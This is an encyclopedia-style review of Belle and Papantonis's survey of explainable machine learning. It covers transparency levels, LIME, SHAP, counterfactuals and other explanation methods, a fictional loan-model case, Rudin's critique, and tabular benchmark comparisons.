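# Belle and Papantonis's "Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning"

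## Where the survey came from and how it separates transparent from opaque models

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) is a survey of methods for explaining the behaviour of machine learning models to people, a field known as explainable AI (XAI). Vaishak Belle and Ioannis Papantonis wrote it at the University of Edinburgh, mainly for data scientists in industry. They argue that these data scientists often do not know the academic literature or struggle to tell its methods apart, so they use industry-standard methods such as SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to a decision. The survey sorts models and explanation methods into types, then gives advice on choosing among them.

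Belle came to the subject from logic. On a personal web page, Belle describes running an Edinburgh lab that tries to unify logic and machine learning, with a more recent emphasis on explainability and ethics, and mentions consulting for major banks. Papantonis studied mathematics and data science in Athens, according to the University of Vienna's profile *Ioannis Papantonis*, before taking an Edinburgh doctorate with a thesis on the same subject, *Transparency* (2023). NatWest Group, one of the largest British banks, helped fund the work, and its data teams supplied use cases and described the problems that financial institutions face. The University of Edinburgh, in *Explainable machine learning work with NatWest Group is discussed in the Scotsman*, describes the paper as a survey of the techniques available to the bank's data scientists. The Royal Society and the research council EPSRC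 provided public funding. Belle and Papantonis declare no conflict of interest and do not assess any NatWest model. The bank's influence is easiest to see in the worked example, a loan decision.

Belle and Papantonis (2020) posted the survey as a preprint on 18 September 2020 and did not revise the preprint. *Frontiers in Big Data* received the paper on 7 April 2021, accepted it on 26 May and published it on 1 July. Between the preprint and publication, Belle (2021) presented the survey at an Edinburgh seminar under the same title, and at an event of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

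The preprint and the journal article have the same classification, tables and worked example. Belle and Papantonis list 91 references and use 20 figures in the preprint, compared with 111 references and 17 figures in the article. Most of the new references support either paragraphs that connect Shapley values, the game-theory idea behind SHAP, with established statistics, or a longer closing discussion of finance, fitting explanations to their audience, and European regulation. The article also explains two kinds of plot in more detail and warns that average effects can mislead. The preprint covers the methods almost as fully as the article but contains almost nothing about regulation.

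### The basic terms and the people who need them

Suppose a bank has records of past loans, with the salary and missed payments of each borrower and a note of whether the borrower repaid. Salary and missed payments are *features*, the input variables. From these records a learning algorithm produces a *model*, which takes the features of a new applicant and returns a decision. (Belle and Papantonis also use "model" for the general technique, such as logistic regression.) One possible model adds up a weighted score:

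score = w₀ + w₁ × salary + w₂ × missed payments

and approves the loan if the score is high enough. Anyone who knows the three weights can check the decision by hand, so the model is *transparent*. Another possible model collects the votes of several hundred decision trees, each of which learned from a different part of the records. Nobody can follow that directly, and it is *opaque*. To explain its decisions the bank needs a *post-hoc* explanation, one that somebody produces after training and without changing the model. A *local* explanation would tell why the model refused this applicant, or applicants much like this one. A *global* explanation would describe how it treats applicants in general.

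Belle and Papantonis name five groups with a stake in such explanations. Data scientists want to debug a model or improve its performance. Business owners care whether it fits the firm's strategy and purpose. Model risk analysts challenge it and check its robustness before approving it. Regulators inspect its reliability and how its decisions affect customers. Consumers want to know how the firm makes decisions and how these could affect them. A refused loan can therefore call for several explanations. The applicant may ask what would have led to approval, while the risk analyst may ask whether a small error in the recorded salary would have reversed the outcome. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list similar audiences, including domain experts and regulators, but not risk analysts.

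The survey draws most heavily on that review, which covers about 400 contributions. Belle and Papantonis took from it the overall taxonomy and the table that rates model families for transparency, and they describe their versions as adapted and slightly modified. They also took its six kinds of post-hoc explanation: text, visualisation, local explanation, explanation by example, simplification and feature relevance. The three levels of transparency come originally from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a 2016 workshop paper in which Lipton questioned the habit of calling linear models interpretable and deep neural networks uninterpretable. Belle and Papantonis's own additions are more practical. They compare thirteen explanation methods, list the advantages and disadvantages of each kind of explanation in a table, and use the loan example to present a strategy for data scientists.

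### Three levels of transparency

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through the whole model. Lipton's test is whether someone could take the input and the model's parameters and do every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton also noticed that this test is ambiguous for trees. A tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions on the way to each answer can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end points. Reaching one decision takes ten steps, but reading the whole tree means reading about a thousand questions. Belle and Papantonis lean towards the stricter interpretation, since they want a simulatable tree to be short enough to memorise. They add that simple parts don't guarantee simulatability, because nobody can keep a very large number of simple rules in mind.

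*Decomposability* is a weaker requirement. Each input, parameter and calculation must make sense separately, but a person need not grasp the model as a whole. In the loan score, w₂ is the change in the score for each missed payment. A weight explains very little if its input means nothing to the reader, as with an anonymous index calculated from two hundred other variables. Even a weight that is easy to understand can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

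Belle and Papantonis use *algorithmic transparency* differently from Lipton, who applied the term to the learning algorithm. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but deep networks had no comparable guarantee. Belle and Papantonis apply the term to the procedure a trained model uses to generate its output. For example, k-nearest neighbours classifies a new case by looking up the most similar old ones. But when they explain why neural networks aren't algorithmically transparent, they cite features of training, namely an elusive loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and the need to approximate the solution. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had already mixed the two meanings in the same way.

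The difference affects which models count as transparent. A trained network turns inputs into outputs by ordinary arithmetic, and one can write down every step, but it is hard to understand what the steps do together. If an open procedure were enough, a deep network would be algorithmically transparent. Belle and Papantonis exclude it by requiring that the user can inspect the model through mathematical analysis, but they do not define how much analysis has to succeed. The later meaning is nonetheless still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of models that are interpretable by design, sorts them by the same three notions and defines algorithmic transparency as a fully open mathematical process from input to output.

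Lipton presented three separate notions, which concern the entire model, its components and its training algorithm. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues ranked them by nesting them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. This nesting fails under Lipton's definitions, because a person could work through a very small neural network by hand without any guarantee that its training had found the best weights. Belle and Papantonis speak of first, second and third levels, and count a model family as transparent if its design satisfies at least one of them.

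A decision tree for loans can pass through all three levels of transparency as it grows. If it has only three questions, on missed payments, salary and type of contract, a loan officer can learn it by heart, and it is simulatable. With more data, the tree might grow to four hundred questions, each as plain as "is the salary above £20,000?". No one can hold the whole tree in mind, but anyone can understand a given question, so the tree is now only decomposable. If the questions then combine features, for example by comparing the ratio of debt to income with a threshold that depends on age and region, individual questions are no longer readable. The tree is then only algorithmically transparent, meaning that one can still trace how it reaches an answer, with mathematical help. If the bank combines hundreds of such trees into a forest, Belle and Papantonis no longer count the result as transparent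 at all. This is why *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its decision trees.

### The model families

The survey's transparency table applies the same reasoning to six families of models. Each entry gives the condition under which a model sits at that level, having grown too large or complex for the one above. For linear regression, the entry under decomposability is "Too many interactions and predictors", which can be misread as a reason why the model is not decomposable. The longer entry in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' original makes clear that the variables are still readable, but there are now so many that a person has to take the model apart to understand it. The table below restates the entries as conditions. The row for trees follows Belle and Papantonis's description in the text, because their table entry for trees does not read clearly as a condition.

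| Family | Simulatable while | Only decomposable when | Only algorithmically transparent when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | predictors are readable and interactions few | predictors and interactions are too many to take in together | variables and interactions need mathematical tools |
| Decision trees | features are few and the tree is short enough to memorise | the tree is too long, but its features are still clear | the tree also relies on complex feature relationships |
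| K-nearest neighbours | the model stays within a person's unaided capacity | variables are too many, but they and the similarity measure are open to separate study | the similarity measure is complex and the variables need mathematical tools |
| Rule-based learners | variables are readable and the rule set is manageable | the rule set is too large to analyse whole | the rules need mathematical tools |
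| Generalised additive models | variables, interactions and functions are understandable | interactions are too complex to simulate | variables and interactions need mathematical tools |
| Bayesian models | the audience understands the variables and their statistical relationships | relationships involve too many variables | relationships and predictors need mathematical tools |

Linear regression predicts a quantity and logistic regression a category, both from a weighted sum, so the weights themselves are the explanation. A decision tree is a hierarchy of questions that ends in answers. K-nearest neighbours gives a new applicant the majority class among the K most similar past applicants, and it is only as clear as its measure of similarity. Rule-based learners produce "if-then" statements, which people use every day, but which become hard to follow as they multiply or lengthen. A generalised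 additive model replaces the fixed weights of the loan score with functions:

score = f₁(salary) + f₂(missed payments)

Each function can be curved, so an extra £5,000 might have a large effect at a low salary and almost none at a high one, and an analyst can plot each curve separately. More flexible curves may fit the data better but be harder to interpret. Bayesian networks show the probabilistic relationships between variables as arrows in a graph. The reader can see which variables depend directly on which others, as long as the graph stays simple.

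Belle and Papantonis treat three families as opaque, and credit them with higher accuracy. Random forests combine the votes of many decision trees, which makes the result unreadable even though each tree may be readable. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. With two features this boundary is a line, but real data have many more dimensions and are often transformed first, so a person cannot picture it. Multi-layer neural networks pass the features through layers of nodes, each of which applies a function to a combination of the previous layer's outputs. After several layers it is unclear how the original features interact or what patterns the network has learned. For all three families the table has "Not applicable" at every level. Belle and Papantonis left out the rows that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had for convolutional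 and recurrent networks, which are designed mainly for images and sequences respectively.

Belle and Papantonis admit that the line between transparent and opaque models is partly a convention. A forest of very few trees could count as transparent, and so could a network with no hidden layers, though neither is of much practical use. Lipton argued that no model family is intrinsically interpretable, since a deep tree or a long list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The survey's own conditions for transparency support Lipton, because nearly all of them concern size and complexity. They are also hard to reconcile with the last column of the table, which marks post-hoc explanation as "Not needed" for all six transparent families. In the text, Belle and Papantonis recommend visualisation even for linear regression when the audience is not expert, and they accept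 that a transparent model may become complex enough to need explaining. The family name is therefore a weak guide for a bank choosing a model, unless the bank also knows how many features and rules the model has.

### The limits the authors set

Belle and Papantonis restrict the survey to models that classify or predict from statistical association. For example, a loan model may associate permanent contracts with higher repayment rates, but it cannot establish that the contracts cause repayment. They expect causality to play a major role in explanation, but leave causal models to future research because many need careful experiments or expert knowledge. They also exclude systems that explicitly model the user's beliefs and expectations.

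Belle and Papantonis also don't cover systems that generate explanations in natural language. They focus on extracting a description of how a model behaves and where its decision boundary lies, such as the line between approval and refusal. Text explanations still appear among the six kinds of explanation taken from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, with a definition broad enough to include logical symbols, but they are missing from the later table of advantages and disadvantages.

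The survey's most important limit is that Belle and Papantonis ran no experiments to compare the models or the explanation methods. They write in a footnote that without such comparisons, and without proper attention to the field of application, their frameworks "purely provide an intuitive picture of model capabilities". They also assume that the data are already clean, although untreated data can affect whether an explanation method works. The entries in their tables are thus informed judgements drawn from the literature. A data scientist can use them to decide what to try first, but would still have to test the chosen method on their own model and data.

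## The explanation methods it covers: LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and others

Suppose the bank has replaced its loan score with a random forest and refuses an applicant based on the forest's output. The survey describes many post-hoc methods that could help explain the refusal. Most of the main ones are *model-agnostic*, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs and so work on any model. *Model-specific* methods use the model's internal structure.

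### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case. LIME fits a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the opaque one, and the surrogate only has to be right near that case. The procedure has five steps:

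1. Describe the case as a list of readable components, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing components at random.
3. Run the opaque model on each copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few components to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

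L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, x is the case, and πₓ is the closeness weight. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the linear version,

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ lists which components each copy still has. D is a distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at twice that distance about 0.02. The penalty is zero for up to K components and infinite beyond that. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

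They also showed that such an explanation can reveal a problem that a high accuracy figure does not. A classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

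LIME can only explain a decision in terms of the components on its list. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches will reveal the reason. A linear surrogate also fails if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, although the user can check the fit on the altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty. The result could vary because both the random copies and the choice of σ affect the coefficients. Belle and Papantonis similarly warn that, for local explanations in general, "near" is hard to define when there are many features, and a slight change to the case may produce a very different explanation.

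### SHAP

SHAP scores features with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the worth of a set of features, v(S), as the output one would expect from the model if only those features were known. Take a loan model with two features:

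| Features known | Approval score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Salary | 0.70 |
| Payment history | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If salary comes first, it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.70, a gain of 0.20. If payment history is already known, salary raises the score from 0.60 to 0.90, a gain of 0.30. Salary's Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Payment history adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.40, the difference between 0.90 and 0.50. The features' individual gains sum to 0.30. The other 0.10 comes from their combination, and the Shapley values split it equally between them.

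For M features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is what i adds to S.

Lundberg and Lee proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only SHAP has all three of these properties. The scores add up to the output (local accuracy), an absent feature scores zero (missingness), and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more (consistency). LIME also sums feature scores, but its weights are chosen by rule of thumb, so it can violate local accuracy or consistency.

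Some evidence suggests that people find SHAP's division natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, told 34 people that fever and cough together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80. The most common answer split the 60 points equally, as SHAP does. This was an easy case with two symmetrical features, so it is weak evidence for models with dozens of features.

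The formula quickly becomes too expensive, because M features form 2ᴹ sets. Twenty features already give over a million sets, and thirty give over a billion. *Kernel SHAP*, the model-agnostic version, therefore evaluates a sample of the sets and estimates all the scores at once by weighted linear regression. It is essentially LIME with no complexity penalty and with a weight that depends on the size s of the set:

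weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

C(M, s) is the number of different sets of s features that can be chosen from M features. With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25, and a set of two gets 0.125. Belle and Papantonis describe SHAP as a linear model built around the case being explained. That description fits Kernel SHAP but not every version of SHAP.

*Tree SHAP* avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. It tracks what share of all the feature sets would reach each end point of a tree, which gives the exact answer without listing the sets. This reduces a factor of 2ᴹ in the running time to D², where M is the number of features and D is the depth of the deepest tree. For 100 features and a depth of 10, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 100. Lundberg, Erion and Lee could explain a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

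### Shapley values when features are correlated

Calculating v(S) requires an assumption about the values of the unknown features. Suppose only the applicant's salary is known, and it is £18,000. One option is to average over the other features as they occur among people who earn £18,000. Kernel SHAP instead assumes that features are independent and draws the rest from all applicants, so it may combine that salary with a £900,000 mortgage. The training data included no such applicant, yet the model's output for this combination affects the explanation. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that the resulting explanations may be very wrong, even for a simple linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP to dependent features and also proposed explaining a prediction by groups of such features.

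Suppose a model adds 0.20 to the average score because of an applicant's salary and ignores savings, but savings always rise and fall exactly with salary. Treating the two features as independent gives salary the whole 0.20 and savings nothing, which describes the model's calculation. Accounting for the correlation gives each feature 0.10, because savings carry the same information as salary.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that both choices cause serious trouble. Respecting the correlations can expose a *proxy*, a harmless-looking feature that stands in for a sensitive one such as race. But it requires a model of how all the features relate, and the scores then depend on which features one includes.

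Their proof of this applies to the loan example. Adding a third feature that exactly copies payment history leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but salary's value rises from 0.25 to about 0.27, while payment history and its copy get about 0.07 each, or 0.13 together instead of 0.15. Two auditors could therefore report different figures for the same model because only one listed the copy. One proposed remedy gives credit to causes before their effects. It solves this problem, but Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

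Assuming the features are independent avoids that difficulty but again produces impossible applicants. For example, if one feature is always the product of two others, changing it alone almost always produces a case that cannot exist.

Another objection applies even when the features are independent. The Shapley value is unique partly because of an axiom called *additivity*, which requires a feature's score for the sum of two models to equal the sum of its scores for each. This suits models that add up separate effects. But suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each with an average of zero. For values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a score of 0.5. The two scores would be equal for any other pair of values too, so the user can't learn the features' relative size from them.

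Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values give people what they want from an explanation. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, but SHAP compares the output with the model's average output, which may not match any real case. People also can't tell from a high Shapley value what to do. Suppose a model's score is 2 − (x − 1)² and x varies around zero with a variance of 1. The average score is 0, and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. That person might conclude that a higher x would help, but 2 is already the highest possible score. Kumar and colleagues also cite Kaur and colleagues, who found in 2020 that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

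These objections show that a Shapley value, even when computed correctly, measures only how far a feature moved the output from its average, given a particular way of filling in the unknown features. Belle and Papantonis understate this. They cite Kumar and colleagues for the point that SHAP's theoretical properties may fail in practice, and later for doubts about the fitness of some techniques. Kumar and colleagues make the stronger claim that exact values with every property intact can still be poor explanations. The survey also cites Slack and colleagues (2020), who showed that a model can mislead both LIME and SHAP.

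### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed version of a case that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set out the approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). Their objective is to find a case that gets the other decision while staying as close as possible to the original. In Belle and Papantonis's example, a refused applicant would have got the loan if they had had a permanent contract.

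What counts as close depends on how one measures distance. Somebody has to decide whether an extra £2,000 of salary is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment, and a different choice can produce a different explanation.

The applicant may also be unable to reach the nearest approved case. A model might have approved the same person at a different age. A permanent contract needs an employer's agreement, and taking a new job to get one would also change the applicant's salary and length of employment. In the survey's second example, the applicant would have succeeded without one missed payment. This explains the refusal well, but the applicant cannot undo the missed payment. Kumar and colleagues point to work by Ustun and others (2019) that restricts the search to features a person can change, a distinction the survey does not make.

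The survey also classifies counterfactuals inconsistently, discussing them under simplification in the text but labelling them "local" in the comparison table. The table is more accurate, because the survey defines simplification as approximating an opaque model with a simpler one, and a counterfactual search builds no simpler model. The survey puts *feature tweaking*, a related method for tree ensembles, under feature relevance, even though it also searches for a similar case with the opposite outcome.

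### Rules, plots and training records

*Anchors* explain a decision with an if-then rule, such as "if salary is above £20,000 and there are no missed payments, the loan is approved". Belle and Papantonis judge a rule by its precision, which is how often similar cases that satisfy it get the same outcome, and its coverage, which is the share of cases that satisfy it. If 300 of 1,000 applicants meet the conditions and the model approves 291 of them, the precision is 97% and the coverage is 30%. Adding conditions can make a rule more precise, but it reduces coverage.

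An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot shows how the model's output for one applicant changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. A *partial dependence* plot shows the average of these curves over all applicants. The average can hide opposing effects. If a longer loan term helps half the applicants and hurts the other half equally, the partial dependence curve is flat. Belle and Papantonis sensibly recommend using both plots. The journal article swaps the sources, crediting ICE plots to Friedman (2001) and partial dependence plots to Goldstein and colleagues (2013). The preprint credits them correctly. The journal probably introduced the mistake by sorting the citations by date and leaving the word "respectively" in place.

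*Deletion diagnostics* explain a model through its training data. The analyst removes a record, retrains the model and measures what changed. A large change means the record was influential, which may point to an error in the data. Cook introduced the idea for linear regression in 1977. Actually retraining a large model for each record is slow, because testing 10,000 records individually means retraining it 10,000 times. The survey describes the method under feature relevance but later, more accurately, groups it with explanations by example.

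*inTrees*, which Deng published in 2014, is model-specific. A random forest already contains thousands of rules, one for each path through each tree, and inTrees selects the most representative. Belle and Papantonis describe two of its measures: frequency, the share of cases that meet a rule's conditions, and error, which counts the cases the rule classifies wrongly. In their example, a rule about income and missed payments covers 80% of customers with no errors. Unlike an anchor, which explains one decision, these rules describe the whole forest, though a short list of them only approximates it.

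### How accurate are the survey's comparison tables?

Belle and Papantonis summarise the strengths and weaknesses of five types of explanation in a table, condensed here:

| Type | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Local | describes the model's behaviour around one case | does not generalise to the whole model; "local" is hard to define; can be unstable |
| Examples | shows representative or influential training records | a person must work out which part of the example matters |
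| Feature relevance | scores each feature for one decision; some methods have theoretical guarantees | unreliable when features are highly correlated; approximation has side effects |
| Simplification | gives rules or models that are easy to understand | the surrogate may imitate the model badly and has limits of its own |
| Visualisation | easy to communicate and usually easy to produce | shows few features at once; a person must interpret the plot |

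The types overlap because "local" describes how much of the model an explanation covers, while the other four describe its form. LIME is both local and a simplification, so the weaknesses in both rows apply to it. Feature relevance methods can cover more than a single decision. For example, permutation importance, which the survey discusses under random forests, shuffles one feature's values across the whole dataset and measures how much worse the model performs.

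The survey is also too pessimistic about surrogates. It says that one usually cannot measure how good the approximation is, but Ribeiro and colleagues measure it on the altered copies, and the survey elsewhere suggests comparing the accuracy of the two models. A better test is *fidelity*, how closely the surrogate matches the opaque model. Fidelity is one of five criteria the survey takes from earlier work on rule extraction, along with comprehensibility, accuracy on new cases, scalability and generality. Belle and Papantonis do not rate the methods against these criteria.

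A second table compares thirteen methods by their technical properties, and some of its entries are wrong or confusing. The column "Swapping" has "No" for Kernel SHAP and "Yes" for the other twelve. Belle and Papantonis say it records whether the order of the features influences a method. On that definition the entry for Tree SHAP is wrong, since Tree SHAP averages over all orderings exactly. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) report in *Explainable AI for Trees* that its estimates have no sampling variability. The entry for Kernel SHAP would also contradict Belle and Papantonis's own complaint that the ordering affects SHAP in practice. The column makes more sense if "Yes" means one can swap the features without changing the result, so the definition is probably reversed. Even then, the complaint does not fit Kernel SHAP well, because Kernel SHAP samples sets of features, not orderings.

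The table's entries on feature independence are more accurate. Kernel SHAP assumes independent features in practice, although Lundberg and Lee present this as an optional shortcut. Tree SHAP does not assume independence by default, but has a setting that assumes it. The table also lists LIME and Quantitative Input Influence as methods that do not assume independence, whereas Lundberg and Lee list both among the methods that do.

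The survey cites *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* for Tree SHAP, but that paper does not contain the method. Tree SHAP appears in Lundberg and Lee's *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, also from 2017. The table lists influence functions, which trace a prediction back to training records, as model-agnostic. But according to the survey's own text, they need the model's gradients, the rates at which its error changes as its parameters change. An ordinary random forest has no gradients of this kind, so the bank could not use influence functions on its loan model.

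## The survey's advice to data scientists and its use since 2021

Belle and Papantonis don't recommend any single method. Each kind of explanation answers a different question, they argue, so a data scientist who relies on one sees only part of the picture. They also found no established way to combine several. They therefore suggest a sequence as a reasonable starting point, to adapt to the application:

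1. If the application needs explainability, try transparent models first.
2. If these perform poorly, or become so complex that nobody can follow them, use an opaque model.
3. Score each feature's influence on a particular decision, using a feature relevance method such as SHAP.
4. Use a simplified model to check whether the same features matter globally.
5. Use a local explanation to find out how small changes to the case affect the outcome.
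6. Plot how the decision changes with a few of the important features.

The sequence is vague about when to give up on a transparent model. Belle and Papantonis set no limit on how much accuracy such a model may lose, so a bank would have to work out what that loss costs in bad loans. They also don't explain what to do if two explanation methods rank the features differently.

Belle and Papantonis give more specific advice on choosing between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. While a data scientist is still comparing many models, a model-agnostic method gives explanations that can be compared across all of them. A model-specific method can be more efficient and need fewer approximations, but the only software for it may be academic. They link to Python and R packages for several of the methods.

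### Jane's loan model

To show the advice in use, Belle and Papantonis invent a data scientist called Jane, who builds a model for approving loans. She wants the best performance she can get while keeping the model explainable. She tries several transparent models, finds their accuracy unsatisfactory, and moves on to opaque ones, among which a random forest does best. She then presents the forest to the bank's stakeholders, and their questions lead her from one method to the next:

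| Question | Method | Jane's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What drove this decision? | SHAP | a score for each feature |
| Does the model rely too much on salary, and at what salary would this decision change? | ICE and partial dependence plots | curves showing the effect of salary for this applicant and on average |
| Why did the model reject someone the bank's experts would have approved? | Counterfactual | the applicant had missed one payment, and would have succeeded with none |
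| How does it treat similar applicants? | Anchors | it approves those with a salary above £20,000 and no missed payments |
| What would happen without some suspicious training records? | Deletion diagnostics | performance would not change, but certain other records could shift the decision boundary |
| Has the model learned anything undesirable overall? | inTrees | a set of rules describing the whole forest |

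Jane needs the plots because SHAP explains the application as it stands, while the stakeholders want to know what the model would do at other salaries. She also departs from the recommended sequence by checking the model's global behaviour last, when the stakeholders ask for it, instead of straight after SHAP. The story is probably more useful than the list because it ties each method to a question that a data scientist might hear.

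The case is fictional, and Belle and Papantonis name no dataset and give no accuracy figures for Jane's models. Every method works at the first attempt, and the stakeholders accept every answer. They accept the counterfactual too quickly, because it shows that the missed payment changed the model's decision, but not that people with one missed payment are bad borrowers. The experts who would have approved the loan could still be right, and Jane would have to check how similar applicants repaid to find out.

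### Does the loan model need to be opaque?

Jane needs most of these methods only because she gave up on transparent models. Belle and Papantonis write that such models often sacrifice performance, but they cite no results on loans. When they introduce opaque models, they refer to accuracy on standard vision datasets. Accuracy on images is a poor guide to accuracy on loans, because a loan application is a row in a table whose features already mean something to people.

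Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. Rudin argues that when data are structured and have meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models, such as random forests, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression or short lists of rules. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. This comparison is weaker than it looks because experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the three rules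 were not compared with a modern learning algorithm. However, Rudin also cites studies in which interpretable and standard machine learning models predicted reoffending about equally well.

Rudin adds that interpretability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when the team could interpret the results, find mistakes in the data and process it again.

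Rudin's other main argument is that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten. Even a surrogate whose outputs match the model's may rely on different features. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. A surrogate could imitate it fairly well using race, and a judge would then wrongly conclude that the model itself used race.

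Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and proposes two rules. The stricter would ban an opaque model wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists, which Rudin thinks might rule out some commercial credit scores. The milder would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, but thinks a flawed decision would be worse.

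In a footnote to Jane's story, Belle and Papantonis acknowledge Rudin's criticism that the usual plot of explainability against accuracy is misleading, but they keep the idea "for the sake of simplicity" because they are mainly concerned with mainstream models. This doesn't answer the objection, since logistic regression and decision trees are mainstream too. Belle and Papantonis gave a more practical reply in a later paper on teaching, *Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bueff, Papantonis and colleagues, 2022). They grant that there are good arguments for transparent models, but expect most businesses to go on using conventional machine learning, which will then need explaining.

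### What the benchmarks show

Research on credit data partly supports Jane. Researchers usually measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 classifiers on several credit datasets in 2015 and found consistent gains of 3 to 5 AUC points for ensembles, the class that includes random forests. If a simpler model ranked 75 of 100 such pairs correctly, an ensemble would rank 78 to 80 correctly. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Alonso and Carbo in which random forests and XGBoost, a method that builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, consistently had the best AUC. But regulated retail lenders still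 use logistic regression as their standard model.

The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a transparent alternative to logistic regression. It is a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* classes the EBM as decomposable. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated generalised additive models and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

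Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, make it possible to check this against strong opaque models. They compared 16 models on 51 tabular datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053, and ranked them with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win ten times for every loss. They also measured how much lower the error of the best model on each dataset was. These are the results for four models after tuning:

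| Model | Type | Elo rating | Average gap to the best model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | transparent | 882 | 31.4% |
| Random forest | opaque | 1150 | 15.9% |
| EBM | transparent | 1236 | 15.0% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | opaque | 1475 | 7.8% |

Based on these ratings, a random forest should beat linear or logistic regression on about 82% of datasets, so Jane would probably be right to find logistic regression less accurate. But the EBM should beat the random forest on about 62% of datasets, so if she left it out, she may have given up transparency without gaining accuracy. If accuracy was her priority, she should have chosen boosted trees, which should beat the EBM about 80% of the time.

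On average, then, choosing the EBM over the best opaque models means giving up some accuracy, but choosing it over Jane's forest does not. Rudin's claim that simple models often do as well is too optimistic for logistic regression on these datasets, but the benchmark cannot test her point about improving the data because all its datasets are fixed. It also covers many subjects besides credit, and the EBM had a small advantage because a few of its training runs exceeded the one-hour limit.

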